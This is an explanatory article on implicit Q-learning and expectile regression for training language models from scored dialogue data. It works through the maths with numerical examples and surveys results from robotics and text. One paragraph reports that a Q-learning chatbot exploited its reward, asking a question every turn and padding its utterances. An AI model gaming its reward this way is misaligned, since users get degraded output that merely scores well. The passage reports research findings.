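# Implicit Q-learning with expectile regression for language generation

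## What problem does implicit Q-learning solve for a language model?

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) is a method of offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximise a reward from a fixed dataset without gathering new experience. Its inventors tested it on simulated robots. Implicit language Q-learning (ILQL) adapts IQL to text. The dataset consists of dialogues or comments, each with a score, and the aim is to train a language model whose writing scores higher than the text it learned from.

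In Visual Dialogue, a dataset of conversations about photographs, one speaker asks questions about a picture they cannot see, and the other answers. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, trained a small language model to play the questioner. Under their basic reward, the questioner loses a point for every turn after which a second model still cannot identify the picture from the conversation. The recorded questioners were already good at making the picture identifiable, so the researchers changed the reward to subtract two more points whenever the answerer says "yes" or "no". The questioner therefore has to avoid questions that lead the answerer to say those words. The recordings are full of yes/no questions, so most of them are mediocre under the new reward. A model that imitated the data averaged −10.85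 per dialogue, while ILQL, trained on the same data, averaged −5.57.

### Text as a sequence of decisions

Snell and colleagues treat each token (a word or a piece of one) as a separate decision. The action a is the next token the model emits, and the state is the history h, which contains all the tokens so far, including the other speaker's. A special end-of-turn token is also an action. Most actions just add a token to the end of the history. The outcome is uncertain only after the end-of-turn token, because the other speaker then replies, and the reply is added to the history before the model chooses again. The other speaker's knowledge and mood do not appear in the text, so strictly speaking this is a partially observed decision process in which the history stands in for the full state.

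In all these tasks, the reward can be nonzero only at the end-of-turn token. In the question "Is the man wearing a hat?", the first word, "Is", makes a yes/no answer likely, but the penalty comes at the end of the turn. The learning method has to carry the penalty back to that word, and it does so with a discount γ, a number just below 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. Snell and colleagues set γ to 0.99. If each word and the question mark count as one token, a penalty of −2 lies seven tokens after "Is" and counts there as −2 × 0.99⁷, or about −1.86.

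Q(h, a) is the estimated total of discounted future rewards after emitting token a following history h. V(h) is the estimated value of the history itself, before the model has chosen a token. Both depend on how the speaker goes on afterwards. If the speaker picks the best token at every later step, Q satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

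Here r is the immediate reward, h′ is the next history in which the model has to choose, and E averages over the other speaker's possible replies. With this Q, the model needs no further planning, because the best token in any history is the one with the highest Q. Learning consists of repeated backups, each moving Q(h, a) towards the right-hand side of the equation. Each round of backups carries the penalty's effect one token further back, until it reaches "Is".

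A model could in principle learn without recorded data, by talking to people, collecting rewards and improving as it goes. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on the field, give dialogue as an example of where this is impractical, because trials with live humans are expensive at the necessary scale. They add that many organisations could instead record the conversations their human operators already hold.

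### Why imitation falls short

Fine-tuning a language model to predict the questioner's tokens in recorded dialogues ignores the scores, so the model asks yes/no questions about as often as the people in the data did. Imitation also compounds mistakes, because one mistake leads to an unfamiliar state, where more follow. Levine and colleagues show that even if every recorded state comes with the optimal action, and the imitator errs with probability ε on states like those in the data, the upper bound on its mistakes over H steps grows with H²ε. The bound grows with Hε for a learner that can also get labels in the states it reaches itself. Offline reinforcement learning has the same problem with compounding mistakes, since it too trains only on recorded histories, but it can use the scores that imitation ignores.

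A better method is to imitate only the best examples. Snell and colleagues tried the top 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the dialogues, and the best setting reached −7.48, a large gain over plain imitation for very little extra work. But this method selects whole dialogues, so it keeps wasted questions from good dialogues and discards clever questions from poor ones. Where the score depends partly on luck, such as an unusually helpful answerer, it also keeps dialogues that scored well by luck. And it cannot combine the good opening of one dialogue with the good ending of another, which researchers call stitching.

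How much stitching matters depends on the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) compared IQL with imitation of the best 10 per cent of trajectories on two groups of simulated robot tasks. In the first group of six tasks, a four-legged robot has to cross a maze, and the recordings contain few or no good complete routes. Filtered imitation scored 134.2 in total on these tasks, against 378.0 for IQL. On nine running and hopping tasks, whose recordings include many near-optimal runs, the totals were 666.2 for filtered imitation and 692.4 for IQL. Filtered imitation can therefore do nearly as well as IQL when the dataset already contains plenty of the desired behaviour.

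### How ordinary Q-learning fails on a fixed dataset

Q-learning looks like the natural way to do better. It goes through the recorded steps, each consisting of a history, a token, a reward and the next history, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared error

[ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]²

The maximum causes the problem because it ranges over the whole vocabulary, while the data contain only one or a few of the tokens that could follow h′. Training corrects Q only at the recorded tokens. The network still outputs a value for every other token, but that value is a by-product of fitting the recorded ones and may be far from the truth. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*.

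Such errors do not cancel out, because taking a maximum favors estimates that are too high. *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that this produces overestimates even when the errors average zero. Suppose that in some history every possible token is truly worth −3, and that the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of ten such estimates averages about −1.5, and the highest of 20,000 averages about +1, even though no reward in the game is ever above zero. A real network's errors are not independent, so these figures are only indicative, but a large vocabulary clearly makes the overestimation worse.

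The inflated number then becomes part of the target for the token before. An excess of 4 at one position adds 3.96 to the target one token earlier and, if nothing corrects it, still adds about 3.3 twenty tokens earlier. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) shows that the error of Q at one step is at most the new fitting error there plus γ times the largest error at the next step. If every round adds a new error of up to δ, the total can approach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. A system that learns by interaction can try the overrated action, get a lower reward than it predicted and reduce its estimate, but a system that learns from a fixed dataset can't run that test.

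Kumar and colleagues also demonstrated this failure with soft actor-critic, a widely used method that likewise backs up the values of actions outside the data. They trained it on recordings of an expert controlling a simulated running robot. The learned Q values were hugely positive, while the actual returns were negative. More data did not close the gap, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the cause.

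For text, the early evidence is less clear. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, applied Q-learning to 14,232 recorded exchanges between people and chatbots, with a vocabulary of 20,000 words as the action space. The bot asked a question in every turn, padded each utterance to the limit of 30 tokens and produced phrases such as "where did you say to me?" People rated its quality at 1.87 on a seven-point scale, against 2.38 for a version with a penalty for diverging from a pretrained language model. Jaques and colleagues expected the large vocabulary to make overestimation worse, but their reward function also favored asking questions, and they attributed the odd dialogue largely to exploitation of that reward. Their comparison does not separate the effects of overestimation and reward exploitation.

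### Learning the value of the data's own behaviour

A safer target drops the maximum and uses the token that actually comes next in the recording:

[ r + γ · Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]², where a′ is the recorded next token

SARSA is named after the parts of each update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. It never uses the value of an unrecorded token, but it learns an average over the ways the recorded speakers continued. Q(h, a) therefore estimates how well things go if the model emits a after h and then continues as the people in the data did. This is called a single-step method because the only improvement over the recorded behaviour comes when the model generates text and favours tokens with high Q.

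Snell and colleagues illustrate the drawback with film reviews. Suppose that we want the most positive sentence possible. Good sentences in the data tend to start with "The movie was" and bad ones with "The movie wasn't", but the very best also start with "The movie wasn't" (as in "wasn't just good, it was superb"). As an invented example with no discount, let every continuation of "was" score 0.5, while nine in ten continuations of "wasn't" score −1 and one in ten scores +1. SARSA values "was" at 0.5 and "wasn't" at 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so the model generates "was". It would have picked the right continuation after "wasn't", but it never generates that word. A second round of improvement would fix this, because "wasn't" is worth +1 to a model that already chooses well after it, and Q-learning makes this improvement in every backup.

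A single step of improvement can be enough. Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues (2021), in *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation*, found that single-step methods beat the best previously reported results of repeated improvement on most of the robot tasks they tried. In their own matched comparison on one hopping task, a single step scored 83.3 and continual improvement 54.2. They attribute this to each new round optimising against the same data and so exploiting the same errors further. Continual improvement did better when the recorded behaviour was random, scoring 16.3 on a running task against 6.9 for a single step. More rounds seem to help when the recorded behaviour is poor but covers many actions. The mazes of Kostrikov and colleagues fit this pattern, since the single-step method they tested totalled 125.3 there, slightly below filtered imitation. In Visual Dialogue with the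 yes/no penalty, the difference was much smaller, with −5.91 for the single-step method and −5.57 for ILQL.

### Many rounds of improvement from recorded actions

In 2019, Kumar and colleagues showed both failures on a small grid where the recorded behaviour mostly heads for the wrong corner. Unrestricted backups spread large errors from rarely visited squares to well-covered ones. Evaluating only the recorded behaviour kept the errors small but led to a poor route. Restricting backups to actions with reasonable support in the data worked better than either.

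The main earlier alternative to IQL is conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou and colleagues introduced in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). It adds a term to the loss that lowers Q for actions the current estimates favour and raises it for actions in the dataset. With enough weight on that term, the estimated value of the learned policy becomes a lower bound on its true value, which removes the incentive to choose unseen actions whose values are overestimated.

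IQL aims to get many rounds of improvement while using only observed actions. Its target is a Bellman equation in which the maximum covers only actions that the behaviour behind the data takes with non-zero probability, called the in-dataset maximum. Finding this maximum directly would require a list of those actions, or a model of the recorded behaviour, whose mistakes could include unseen actions. IQL instead fits V(h) to the Q values of recorded actions with an asymmetric squared error, the expectile loss, which places V near the top of those values. V(h′) then replaces the maximum in the backup. The targets for training Q and V never include the value of an unrecorded action, but the backups still pass the value of good choices back through many steps, as in Q-learning.

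Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced IQL in 2021 for control tasks. Control researchers still build on it. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses it as a test bed because its value targets do not depend on the policy later derived from them. Snell and colleagues, including Kostrikov and Levine, brought the method to text in 2022 and presented the work at ICLR in 2023. Their method, ILQL, learns Q and V in the same way as IQL, but instead of training a separate policy, it adds the learned values to the scores that an ordinary fine-tuned language model gives to each possible next token.

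## How does expectile regression approximate the best action in the data?

Training processes the recorded tokens one at a time, so it never has a complete list from which to pick the one with the highest Q. Ordinary regression works well with data that arrive this way, but it estimates the average Q. The expectile loss is still a regression loss, but it weights errors in one direction more heavily than errors in the other.

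### The loss and its balance point

Let u = Q(h, a) − V(h) be the gap between the Q value of a recorded token and the current estimate. The loss is

L(u) = |τ − 1(u < 0)| · u²

where 1(u < 0) equals 1 if u is negative and 0 otherwise. A token better than the estimate costs τu², and a worse one costs (1 − τ)u². At τ = 0.5 the two sides cost the same, and the V with the lowest average loss is the mean. At τ = 0.9, an estimate that is 2 too low costs 3.6, while one that is 2 too high costs only 0.4, so the best V lies well above the mean.

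To find exactly where, average the loss over the tokens that follow h in the data and set its derivative with respect to V to zero. The squares become plain distances:

τ · E[max(Q − V, 0)] = (1 − τ) · E[max(V − Q, 0)]

The left-hand expectation is the mean amount by which Q exceeds V, and the right-hand one is the mean amount by which Q falls below V. Each mean includes all tokens, counting those on the other side of V as zero. As V rises, the excess shrinks and the shortfall grows, so the two sides are equal at only one value of V, the τ-expectile of Q.

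Expectiles come from econometrics. Newey and Powell (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*, proposed expectile regression to summarise the whole distribution of an outcome given some explanatory variables. They used it to test whether the errors of a linear model have constant spread and a symmetric distribution. Kostrikov and colleagues use only one upper expectile, to approximate a maximum.

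### An example with three tokens

Suppose three tokens follow some history in the data. The first has Q = 0 and appears half the time, the second has Q = 4 and appears 40 per cent of the time, and the third has Q = 10 and appears 10 per cent of the time. The mean Q is 2.6 and the in-dataset maximum is 10.

With finitely many values there is an exact way to compute the expectile, which Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve set out in *An expectile computation cookbook*. Guess which values lie above V, give those the weight τ and the others 1 − τ, take the weighted average, and check that the answer agrees with the guess. For τ = 0.9, guess that only the token worth 10 lies above V:

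V = [0.1 × (0.5 × 0 + 0.4 × 4) + 0.9 × (0.1 × 10)] / [0.1 × (0.5 + 0.4) + 0.9 × 0.1] = 1.06 / 0.18 ≈ 5.89

The value 5.89 lies between 4 and 10, so the guess was right. If we had guessed that the token worth 4 was also above V, the average would have been 4.68, which is greater than 4 and contradicts that guess. The balance condition also holds at 5.89. The mean excess is 0.41 and the mean shortfall is 3.70, so 0.9 times the excess and 0.1 times the shortfall are both about 0.37.

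The same calculation gives V = 2.6 at τ = 0.5, 3.64 at τ = 0.7 and about 9.31 at τ = 0.99. V climbs slowly at first and then steeply. Up to about τ = 0.77, each additional 0.01 of τ adds 0.05 to V. Going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 0.24, and from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.59. The derivatives in *Z-Estimation under Unignorably Large Clusters* (2026), a work on statistical estimation, imply that V rises with τ at a rate equal to the mean distance between Q and V, divided by the average weight in the loss. Near τ = 1, few tokens are above V and almost every token has a tiny weight, so the divisor is small and V rises steeply. A small change in τ there can change the training targets considerably.

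Training does not require computing these sums or knowing the frequencies. Each recorded token pushes V towards its own Q in proportion to its weight times the distance between them. If V is currently 5, the token worth 10 pushes it up by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, while the other two push it down by 0.1 and 0.5. The upward push occurs only one time in ten, but the average push is still +0.16, so V rises until the pushes cancel at 5.89. Because each token appears in the data at its own frequency, ordinary stochastic gradient descent gives unbiased gradients for this loss, as Kostrikov and colleagues point out.

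### Why V tends to the in-dataset maximum

Raising τ raises V, unless all the tokens have the same Q, in which case V equals that Q for every τ. Otherwise, at the old V, a larger τ increases the left side of the balance and reduces the right side, so V must rise to restore equality. V can't exceed the highest Q in the data, because there would then be a shortfall but no excess to balance it.

It remains to show that V gets all the way there. Pick any level m below the highest Q. Let A be the mean excess above m and B the mean shortfall below it. A is positive however rare the tokens above m are, provided that they have some probability. V lies above m exactly when τA is greater than (1 − τ)B, which means when

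τ > B / (A + B)

Since A is positive, this threshold is below 1. V therefore exceeds any given value below the maximum once τ is close enough to 1, so it converges to the maximum as τ approaches 1. Kostrikov and colleagues state this result as a lemma for any bounded random variable and sketch a proof from monotonicity and the upper bound. The boundedness condition holds with a finite vocabulary because each history has only finitely many Q values. *Expectile Asymptotics* (2015) shows, assuming only a finite mean, that the expectile is continuous and strictly increasing in τ and takes every value between the two ends of the distribution.

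Tokens that never follow h in the data have probability zero, so they add nothing to A or B. Even if such a token had an inflated Q of 50, V would stay at 5.89 for τ = 0.9 and the limit would stay at 10.

The threshold also shows how close τ must be to 1 for V to approach the best token's value. In the three-token example, V passes 9 only when τ exceeds 0.985, and 9.9 only when τ exceeds 0.9986. Kostrikov and colleagues used much lower levels, 0.9 for the mazes and 0.7 for the running and hopping tasks. They note that a larger τ approximates the maximum better but makes the optimisation harder. This may be because V then depends almost entirely on a few samples. In the example, at τ = 0.99, the best token makes up 10 per cent of the data but receives 92 per cent of the total weight.

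### How much a rare token counts

The gap between the limit and practice is widest for good tokens that the recorded speakers seldom chose. Suppose one token is worth 1 and has frequency p, and everything else is worth 0. The balance condition becomes τp(1 − V) = (1 − τ)(1 − p)V, and so

V = τp / (τp + (1 − τ)(1 − p))

Daouia and colleagues derive the same expression, arranged differently, as the expectile of a coin toss. It is easier to read in terms of odds:

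V / (1 − V) = [τ / (1 − τ)] × [p / (1 − p)]

The expectile multiplies the odds of the good token by a fixed factor, which is 9 at τ = 0.9 and 99 at τ = 0.99. This brings V near 1 if the token is common, but if the token appears only once in a thousand times, V is still about 0.009 at τ = 0.9.

| Frequency of the good token | V at τ = 0.7 | V at τ = 0.9 | V at τ = 0.99 | V at τ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
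| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.083 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.001 | 0.0023 | 0.0089 | 0.090 | 0.50 |

V reaches half the good token's value when τ = 1 − p. For a token with a frequency of one in a thousand, this requires τ = 0.999, and reaching 90% of the value requires τ ≈ 0.9999.

In the film-review example from Snell and colleagues, with the invented scores used earlier, SARSA values "was" at 0.5 and "wasn't" at −0.8, although one in ten continuations of "wasn't" scores +1. If we treat each continuation as a single token, the expectile at τ = 0.9 raises the value of the history after "wasn't" to 0. This is still below 0.5, so the model continues to prefer "was" and never reaches the superb reviews. "Wasn't" comes out ahead only when τ is above about 0.964. IQL therefore backs up the value of the best recorded choice as τ approaches 1, but at ordinary settings it does so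 only for choices that are common in the data.

Taking an expectile is similar to drawing several samples and keeping the best. As a remedy for extrapolation error, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed training a generative model of the recorded actions, drawing N candidates from it, and taking the one with the highest Q. Kostrikov and colleagues remark that N plays a similar role to τ. The two methods give close results for rare tokens. If a token of frequency 0.001 has value 1 and all others have value 0, the best of nine draws averages 0.00896, and the expectile at τ = 0.9 is 0.00893. For more common tokens the expectile is lower. In the three-token example it is 5.89, while the best of nine draws averages 7.67. Sampling from a model can also produce actions that are not in the data, a risk the expectile avoids.

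### The policy that V describes

V(h) is supposed to be the value of a history, and a value always presupposes some way of choosing tokens. SARSA's presupposes the recorded speakers, and Q-learning's presupposes a perfect chooser. At τ = 0.9 the expectile presupposes something in between, and the balance condition shows what. Writing w for the weight in the loss, which is τ for tokens above V and 1 − τ for tokens below it, and π_β(a | h) for the frequency of token a after h in the data, the condition rearranges to

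V(h) = Σ w(a) π_β(a | h) Q(h, a) / Σ w(a) π_β(a | h)

So V is exactly the average Q of a speaker who follows the data but picks tokens with Q above V more often and tokens with Q below V less often, weighting their frequencies in the data by τ and 1 − τ respectively. *Convex-Hull-Neighborhood Smooth Dual Generalization* (2026), a paper on offline reinforcement learning, proves this in a few lines from the same condition. In the running example, the implied frequencies are as follows.

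| τ | V | Token with Q = 0 | Token with Q = 4 | Token with Q = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.60 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 3.64 | 30% | 56% | 14% |
| 0.9 | 5.89 | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 9.31 | 5% | 4% | 92% |

As τ rises, the token worth 4 first gains probability and then loses it, because V rises above 4. At τ = 0.9, both this token and the worthless one lie below V, so the ratio between their probabilities under the implicit policy is the same as in the data. Relative to the data, the implicit policy can favor a better token over a worse one by a factor of at most τ/(1 − τ), which is 9 at τ = 0.9, however large the difference in Q.

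*A Remark on the Structure of Expectiles* (2013), a paper on the mathematics of financial risk, describes a lower expectile as the worst average obtainable by reweighting the outcomes, when no outcome's weight may be more than a fixed multiple of another's. Reversing the signs shows that an upper expectile is the best such average. So V is the highest average Q that any policy could achieve at this step if, relative to the data, it may favour one token over another by a factor of at most τ/(1 − τ). The choice of τ therefore limits how far the policy may depart from the data.

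Hansen-Estruch, Kostrikov and colleagues (2023), in *IDQL*, generalised the argument to other losses. Take any convex loss f whose slope is zero at zero. At the best V, the average slope f′(Q − V) is zero. Because the slope has the same sign as the gap u = Q − V, we can write it as u times the positive number |f′(u)|/|u|. V is then the average of Q under the data reweighted by |f′(u)|/|u|. For the squared losses in the expectile, dividing by |u| leaves a constant on each side of V, hence the two weights. Other losses imply other speakers. An exponential loss with strength α gives

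V(h) = (1/α) · log Σ π_β(a | h) exp(α Q(h, a))

The exponential loss does not cap the weight a token can receive. With α = 1, it puts V at 7.71 in the three-token example, and overestimating a token's Q value by 5 multiplies its term in the sum by about 148. When Hansen-Estruch and colleagues compared the losses on standard simulated robot tasks, the expectile loss did best, and the exponential loss was unstable and scored lower. Its sensitivity to errors in Q may be part of the reason, although they did not test that effect separately.

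They also compared two ways of acting on the learned values. Sampling actions from the implicit policy did worse than sampling candidates from a model of the data and taking the one with the highest Q. They attribute this to the probability that the implicit policy still assigns to poor actions. In the example above, it would choose one of the two inferior tokens half the time at τ = 0.9.

This matters for ILQL, which doesn't sample from the implicit policy either. It adds a multiple of the advantage to the log-probabilities, so a token's weight grows exponentially with its Q value, whereas the implicit policy behind V uses only two weights. The values therefore describe a somewhat different policy from the one that generates the text. A greedier policy may do better than V predicts, provided that the Q values are accurate enough to rely on more heavily.

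### Expectile or quantile?

Quantiles are a more familiar way than expectiles to describe the upper part of a distribution. The τ-quantile is the point with a share τ of the data below it, and quantile regression finds it by replacing u² with |u| in the expectile loss. In the three-token example, the quantile is 4 for levels between 0.5 and 0.9 and jumps to 10 above 0.9. The 0.95-quantile therefore equals the maximum, while the 0.95-expectile is 7.36.

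A τ-quantile equals the best token's value when that token's frequency is above 1 − τ, which is an advantage for finding a maximum. Below that frequency, the quantile stays the same however good the token is. If the best token were worth 100 instead of 10, the 0.8-quantile would stay at 4, while the 0.8-expectile would rise from 4.3 to 32. Daouia and colleagues explain that quantiles depend only on how frequent extreme values are, while expectiles also depend on their size. Whether this helps depends on the quality of Q, because an overestimated continuation raises the expectile just as a rare but excellent one does. If training put the best token at 14 instead of 10, V at τ = 0.9 would rise by 2.

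Kostrikov and colleagues give mainly practical reasons for choosing expectiles over quantiles. They need a single estimate near the top of the distribution, not the full set of quantiles, and expectile regression requires only a small change to the squared error already used in reinforcement learning code. They also report that it worked somewhat better than quantile regression in their trials. A comparison by Hansen-Estruch and colleagues also favored expectiles, though both versions performed well. They ran the quantile version at levels of 0.6 and 0.8 and the expectile version at 0.7 and 0.9, so the same τ need not mean the same optimism under the two losses.

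*An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (2025) lists less computation, smoother estimates and better use of the data as further advantages of expectiles. Smoothness matters particularly here because V becomes the training target for Q. If the best token's share of the data rises from 19 to 21 per cent and the middle token's share falls by the same amount, the 0.8-quantile jumps from 4 to 10, while the 0.8-expectile moves from 5.63 to 5.87.

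Recent work on robots has nevertheless returned to quantiles. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) trained a single control policy for 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking shelves and brewing tea. The method builds on IQL, but its value network outputs a probability for each of 201 possible values between −0.1 and 1.1, instead of a single number. The network learns the distribution of Q over the recorded actions, and the backup uses a quantile of that distribution. The paper proves that, with unlimited capacity and fine enough steps between values, learning the distribution and then computing a statistic from it gives the same answer as regressing on that statistic directly. Any benefit must therefore come from using a different statistic, easier learning, or other uses of the distribution.

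One such use is to vary τ from state to state. Wang and colleagues lower τ where the predicted distribution is spread out, to guard against overestimation, and raise it where the distribution is concentrated. After training on recorded data alone, their method averaged 0.88 over the eight tasks, compared with 0.84 for a version with ordinary expectile regression. After the robots went on learning from new experience, their method averaged 0.95 and the expectile version 0.88. Most of the gain in this second stage came from the four long tasks, where their method averaged 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the expectile version.

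Wang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that a single number averages out rare but repeatable successes. Their second comparison, however, suggests that the offline gain comes from adapting τ to each state. With τ fixed at 0.52, the average under the varying schedule, the distributional method scored 0.84 on recorded data, no better than expectile regression. They did not report a fixed-τ version for the online stage, where the gain was larger, so it remains unclear how much the quantile itself contributes there.

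## Why are two value functions learned, and what happens over many steps?

In the examples so far, the Q values were fixed, and the expectile summarised them at a single history. During training, Q must also be learned from rewards and the values of later histories, so the expectile at each history affects the expectiles at earlier ones. IQL learns separate Q and V functions to do this. Kostrikov and colleagues first consider a simpler version with a single function, then reject it.

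### The trouble with a single function

SARSA fits Q(h, a) to the reward plus the discounted Q of the next recorded token. To move from the recorded speakers' average choice towards their best one, it seems enough to replace the squared error with the expectile loss:

L_τ( r + γ · Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) )

The target in this loss varies because the recorded speakers chose better and worse next tokens a′, and because the other speaker gave more and less helpful replies, which led to different next histories h′. An upper expectile moves towards high targets whether they came from a good choice of token, which a model can repeat, or from a lucky reply, which it can't make the other speaker repeat.

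Suppose a questioner can end a turn after either of two questions. After the safe question, the rest of the conversation is always worth 0.5. After the risky one, it is worth 1 if the answerer volunteers a useful detail, which happens one time in five, and 0 otherwise, so it is worth 0.2 on average. At τ = 0.9, the expectile multiplies the odds of the good outcome by 9, from 1 to 4 up to 9 to 4, and the estimate is 0.69. The model would therefore ask the risky question and get 0.2 on average instead of 0.5. Raising τ makes the error worse because it moves the estimate closer to 1.

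*Value Improved Actor Critic Algorithms* (2024) describes a network trained this way as potentially risk-seeking, and notes that this problem disappears when each action has only one possible outcome. Ghanem and Ghogho (2026) prove a version of this in *Upper-Expectile Multi-Step Q-Learning for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*. They show that if outcomes aren't random, applying an expectile directly to the error of Q never pushes Q above its optimal value. In text, outcomes are random only at the end-of-turn token, when the other speaker replies.

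### Separating choices from outcomes

Kostrikov and colleagues solve the problem with two losses, each averaged over the recorded steps:

L_V = E[ L_τ( Q̂(h, a) − V(h) ) ]

L_Q = E[ ( r + γ · V(h′) − Q(h, a) )² ]

The first loss takes an expectile over the tokens recorded after h. The second is a squared error, so Q(h, a) converges to the mean over the replies that followed a. Q̂ is a copy of Q that changes slowly, which keeps the targets for V steady. Neither loss uses the next recorded token a′, because V(h′) already summarises the choices available at h′. In the example, Q is now 0.5 for the safe question and 0.2 for the risky one. If the recorded questioners asked each half the time, V at τ = 0.9 is 0.47, just below the value of the better choice.

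An example of one round of updates uses a recorded step with no reward, τ = 0.9, γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. The current estimates are V(h) = 0.4, Q(h, a) = Q̂(h, a) = 0.6 and V(h′) = 0.8.

1. Q̂ exceeds V(h) by 0.2, so the error has weight 0.9. The slope of the loss is 2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.36, and V(h) rises by a tenth of that, to 0.436. Had Q̂ been 0.2 below V(h), V(h) would have fallen only to 0.396.
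2. The target for Q(h, a) is 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.792, which is 0.192 above the estimate. The slope is 0.384, and Q(h, a) rises to about 0.638.
3. Q̂ moves a small part of the way towards the new Q. Kostrikov and colleagues set this to 0.5 per cent.

These steps treat each estimate as an entry in a table, but in a neural network, updating one estimate shifts the estimates for similar histories too. To counteract overestimation, Kostrikov and colleagues also train two Q functions and use the lower of the two values when fitting V.

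### Is the second function worth its cost?

The argument for separating Q and V is sound, but learning a second function adds another possible source of error. Omura, Ota and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator*, using a simulated hopping robot that kept learning from new experience. They added random noise to the robot's actions so that outcomes varied. Q alone scored higher than Q and V together at every noise level, which they attribute to the extra network's approximation error. With τ fixed, however, the scores for Q alone fell faster as the noise grew, as expected if Q alone overvalues actions that had lucky outcomes.

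Ghanem and Ghogho also prefer a single function. Their method adds up the rewards of several recorded steps before using an estimated value, and applies the expectile to the resulting error in Q. On two robot tasks it clearly beat a version that uses the expectile to learn V, although both versions used settings chosen for the single function. They also bound the overestimation that luck can cause. For one-step backups with random outcomes, their condition guarantees against overestimation only at τ = 0.5, the ordinary mean. Over several steps the condition allows a higher τ, because the poor actions in the recorded data lower the estimate and offset some of the effect of luck.

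A maze with teleporters tests the effect of lucky outcomes more directly. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) includes one in a benchmark where simulated robots learn from recordings to reach any given position. A robot that enters a teleporter comes out at random at one of three exits, one of which is a dead end. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of teleporters from zero to four and tested HIQL, which learns only V and so takes its expectile over actions and outcomes together. With long recordings, HIQL did well without teleporters and much worse as their number increased. With short recordings, it failed without teleporters, and with them it reached the goal about a third of the time by relying on chance teleports.

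Learning Q as well did not fix this. Park and colleagues compared GCIVL, which learns only V, with GCIQL, which learns Q and V as IQL does. GCIVL had the higher success rate on all five teleporter datasets that give the robot its coordinates, for example 39 per cent against 17 for a four-legged robot trained on short recordings. GCIVL also led in some mazes without teleporters, so the gap probably has causes other than luck. A squared error can average out luck only if the data contain several outcomes of the same choice, or of choices that the network treats as similar. This condition is hard to meet in text, because a given reply usually appears once.

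### What repeated backups converge to

Suppose that training minimises both losses exactly. The two functions then satisfy

V_τ(h) = the τ-expectile of Q_τ(h, a) over the recorded tokens a

Q_τ(h, a) = r(h, a) + γ · E[ V_τ(h′) ]

Each line depends on the other, so it is not obvious that a solution exists. Ghanem and Ghogho list a property of expectiles that helps show one does: if every value changes by at most c, so does the expectile. Averages have the same property, and the discount then shrinks the change to at most γc. A backup therefore reduces the gap between any two candidate solutions to at most γ times its previous size. When γ is below 1, exactly one solution exists, and repeated backups approach it from any starting point.

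At a single history, a higher τ gives a higher expectile. Kostrikov and colleagues extend this to whole sequences by changing τ one step at a time. They start with the value under a lower level τ₁ and raise the level to τ₂ for the first choice only, which can't lower the value. Raising it for the second choice as well can't lower the values at the second history. Since averages and expectiles never decrease when their inputs rise, the value at the first history can't fall either. Repeating this replaces τ₁ with τ₂ at every step, so V at τ₂ is at least as high as V at τ₁ in every history.

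The learned value also can't exceed the value of the best policy that uses only recorded choices. An expectile is never higher than the highest recorded Q, so no backup gives more than the in-dataset maximum would. Kostrikov and colleagues call this upper limit the optimal value constrained to the dataset, and their main theorem is that V_τ converges to it as τ tends to 1.

Their proof is one line, which combines the ceiling with the single-history limit. The balance condition for expectiles fills in the steps and also gives a rate. Let a token have frequency p after h, and let R be the largest possible difference between two values there. If the token's Q lies above V, it alone contributes τp(Q − V) to the upper side of the balance, while the lower side is at most (1 − τ)R. Hence

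Q_τ(h, a) − V_τ(h) ≤ (1 − τ)R / (τp)

For the best token in each history, one expectile loses at most the right-hand side above. Losses from later histories add to this, discounted by γ per step, so the total shortfall is at most (1 − τ)R / (τp(1 − γ)), where p is now the lowest frequency of a best token in any history. This bound goes to zero as τ approaches 1 for any fixed p above zero, but at γ = 0.99 it is 100 times the bound for one step.

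The theorem requires that values are bounded, that both losses are minimized exactly for every history, and that there is enough data for the recorded frequencies and average outcomes to match the true ones. Real training meets the last two conditions only roughly. The optimum is the best that the recorded choices allow, which may not be the best possible overall.

### Five forks in a row

A small example shows how much is lost at the values of τ that people use. The task has five forks, and at each one the recorded speakers choose the right token half the time. A wrong token ends the task with a reward of 0, and five right tokens earn a reward of 1, with no discount.

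At the last fork, the right token is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. With equal frequencies, the τ-expectile of these values is τ, so V at the last fork is 0.9 when τ = 0.9. The right token at the fourth fork is therefore worth 0.9, and V there is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The values at the third, second and first forks are 0.729, 0.656 and 0.590. In general, V at the start of a chain with n forks is τⁿ.

| Number of forks | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.7 | τ = 0.9 | τ = 0.99 | Optimum |
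|---|---|---|---|---|---|
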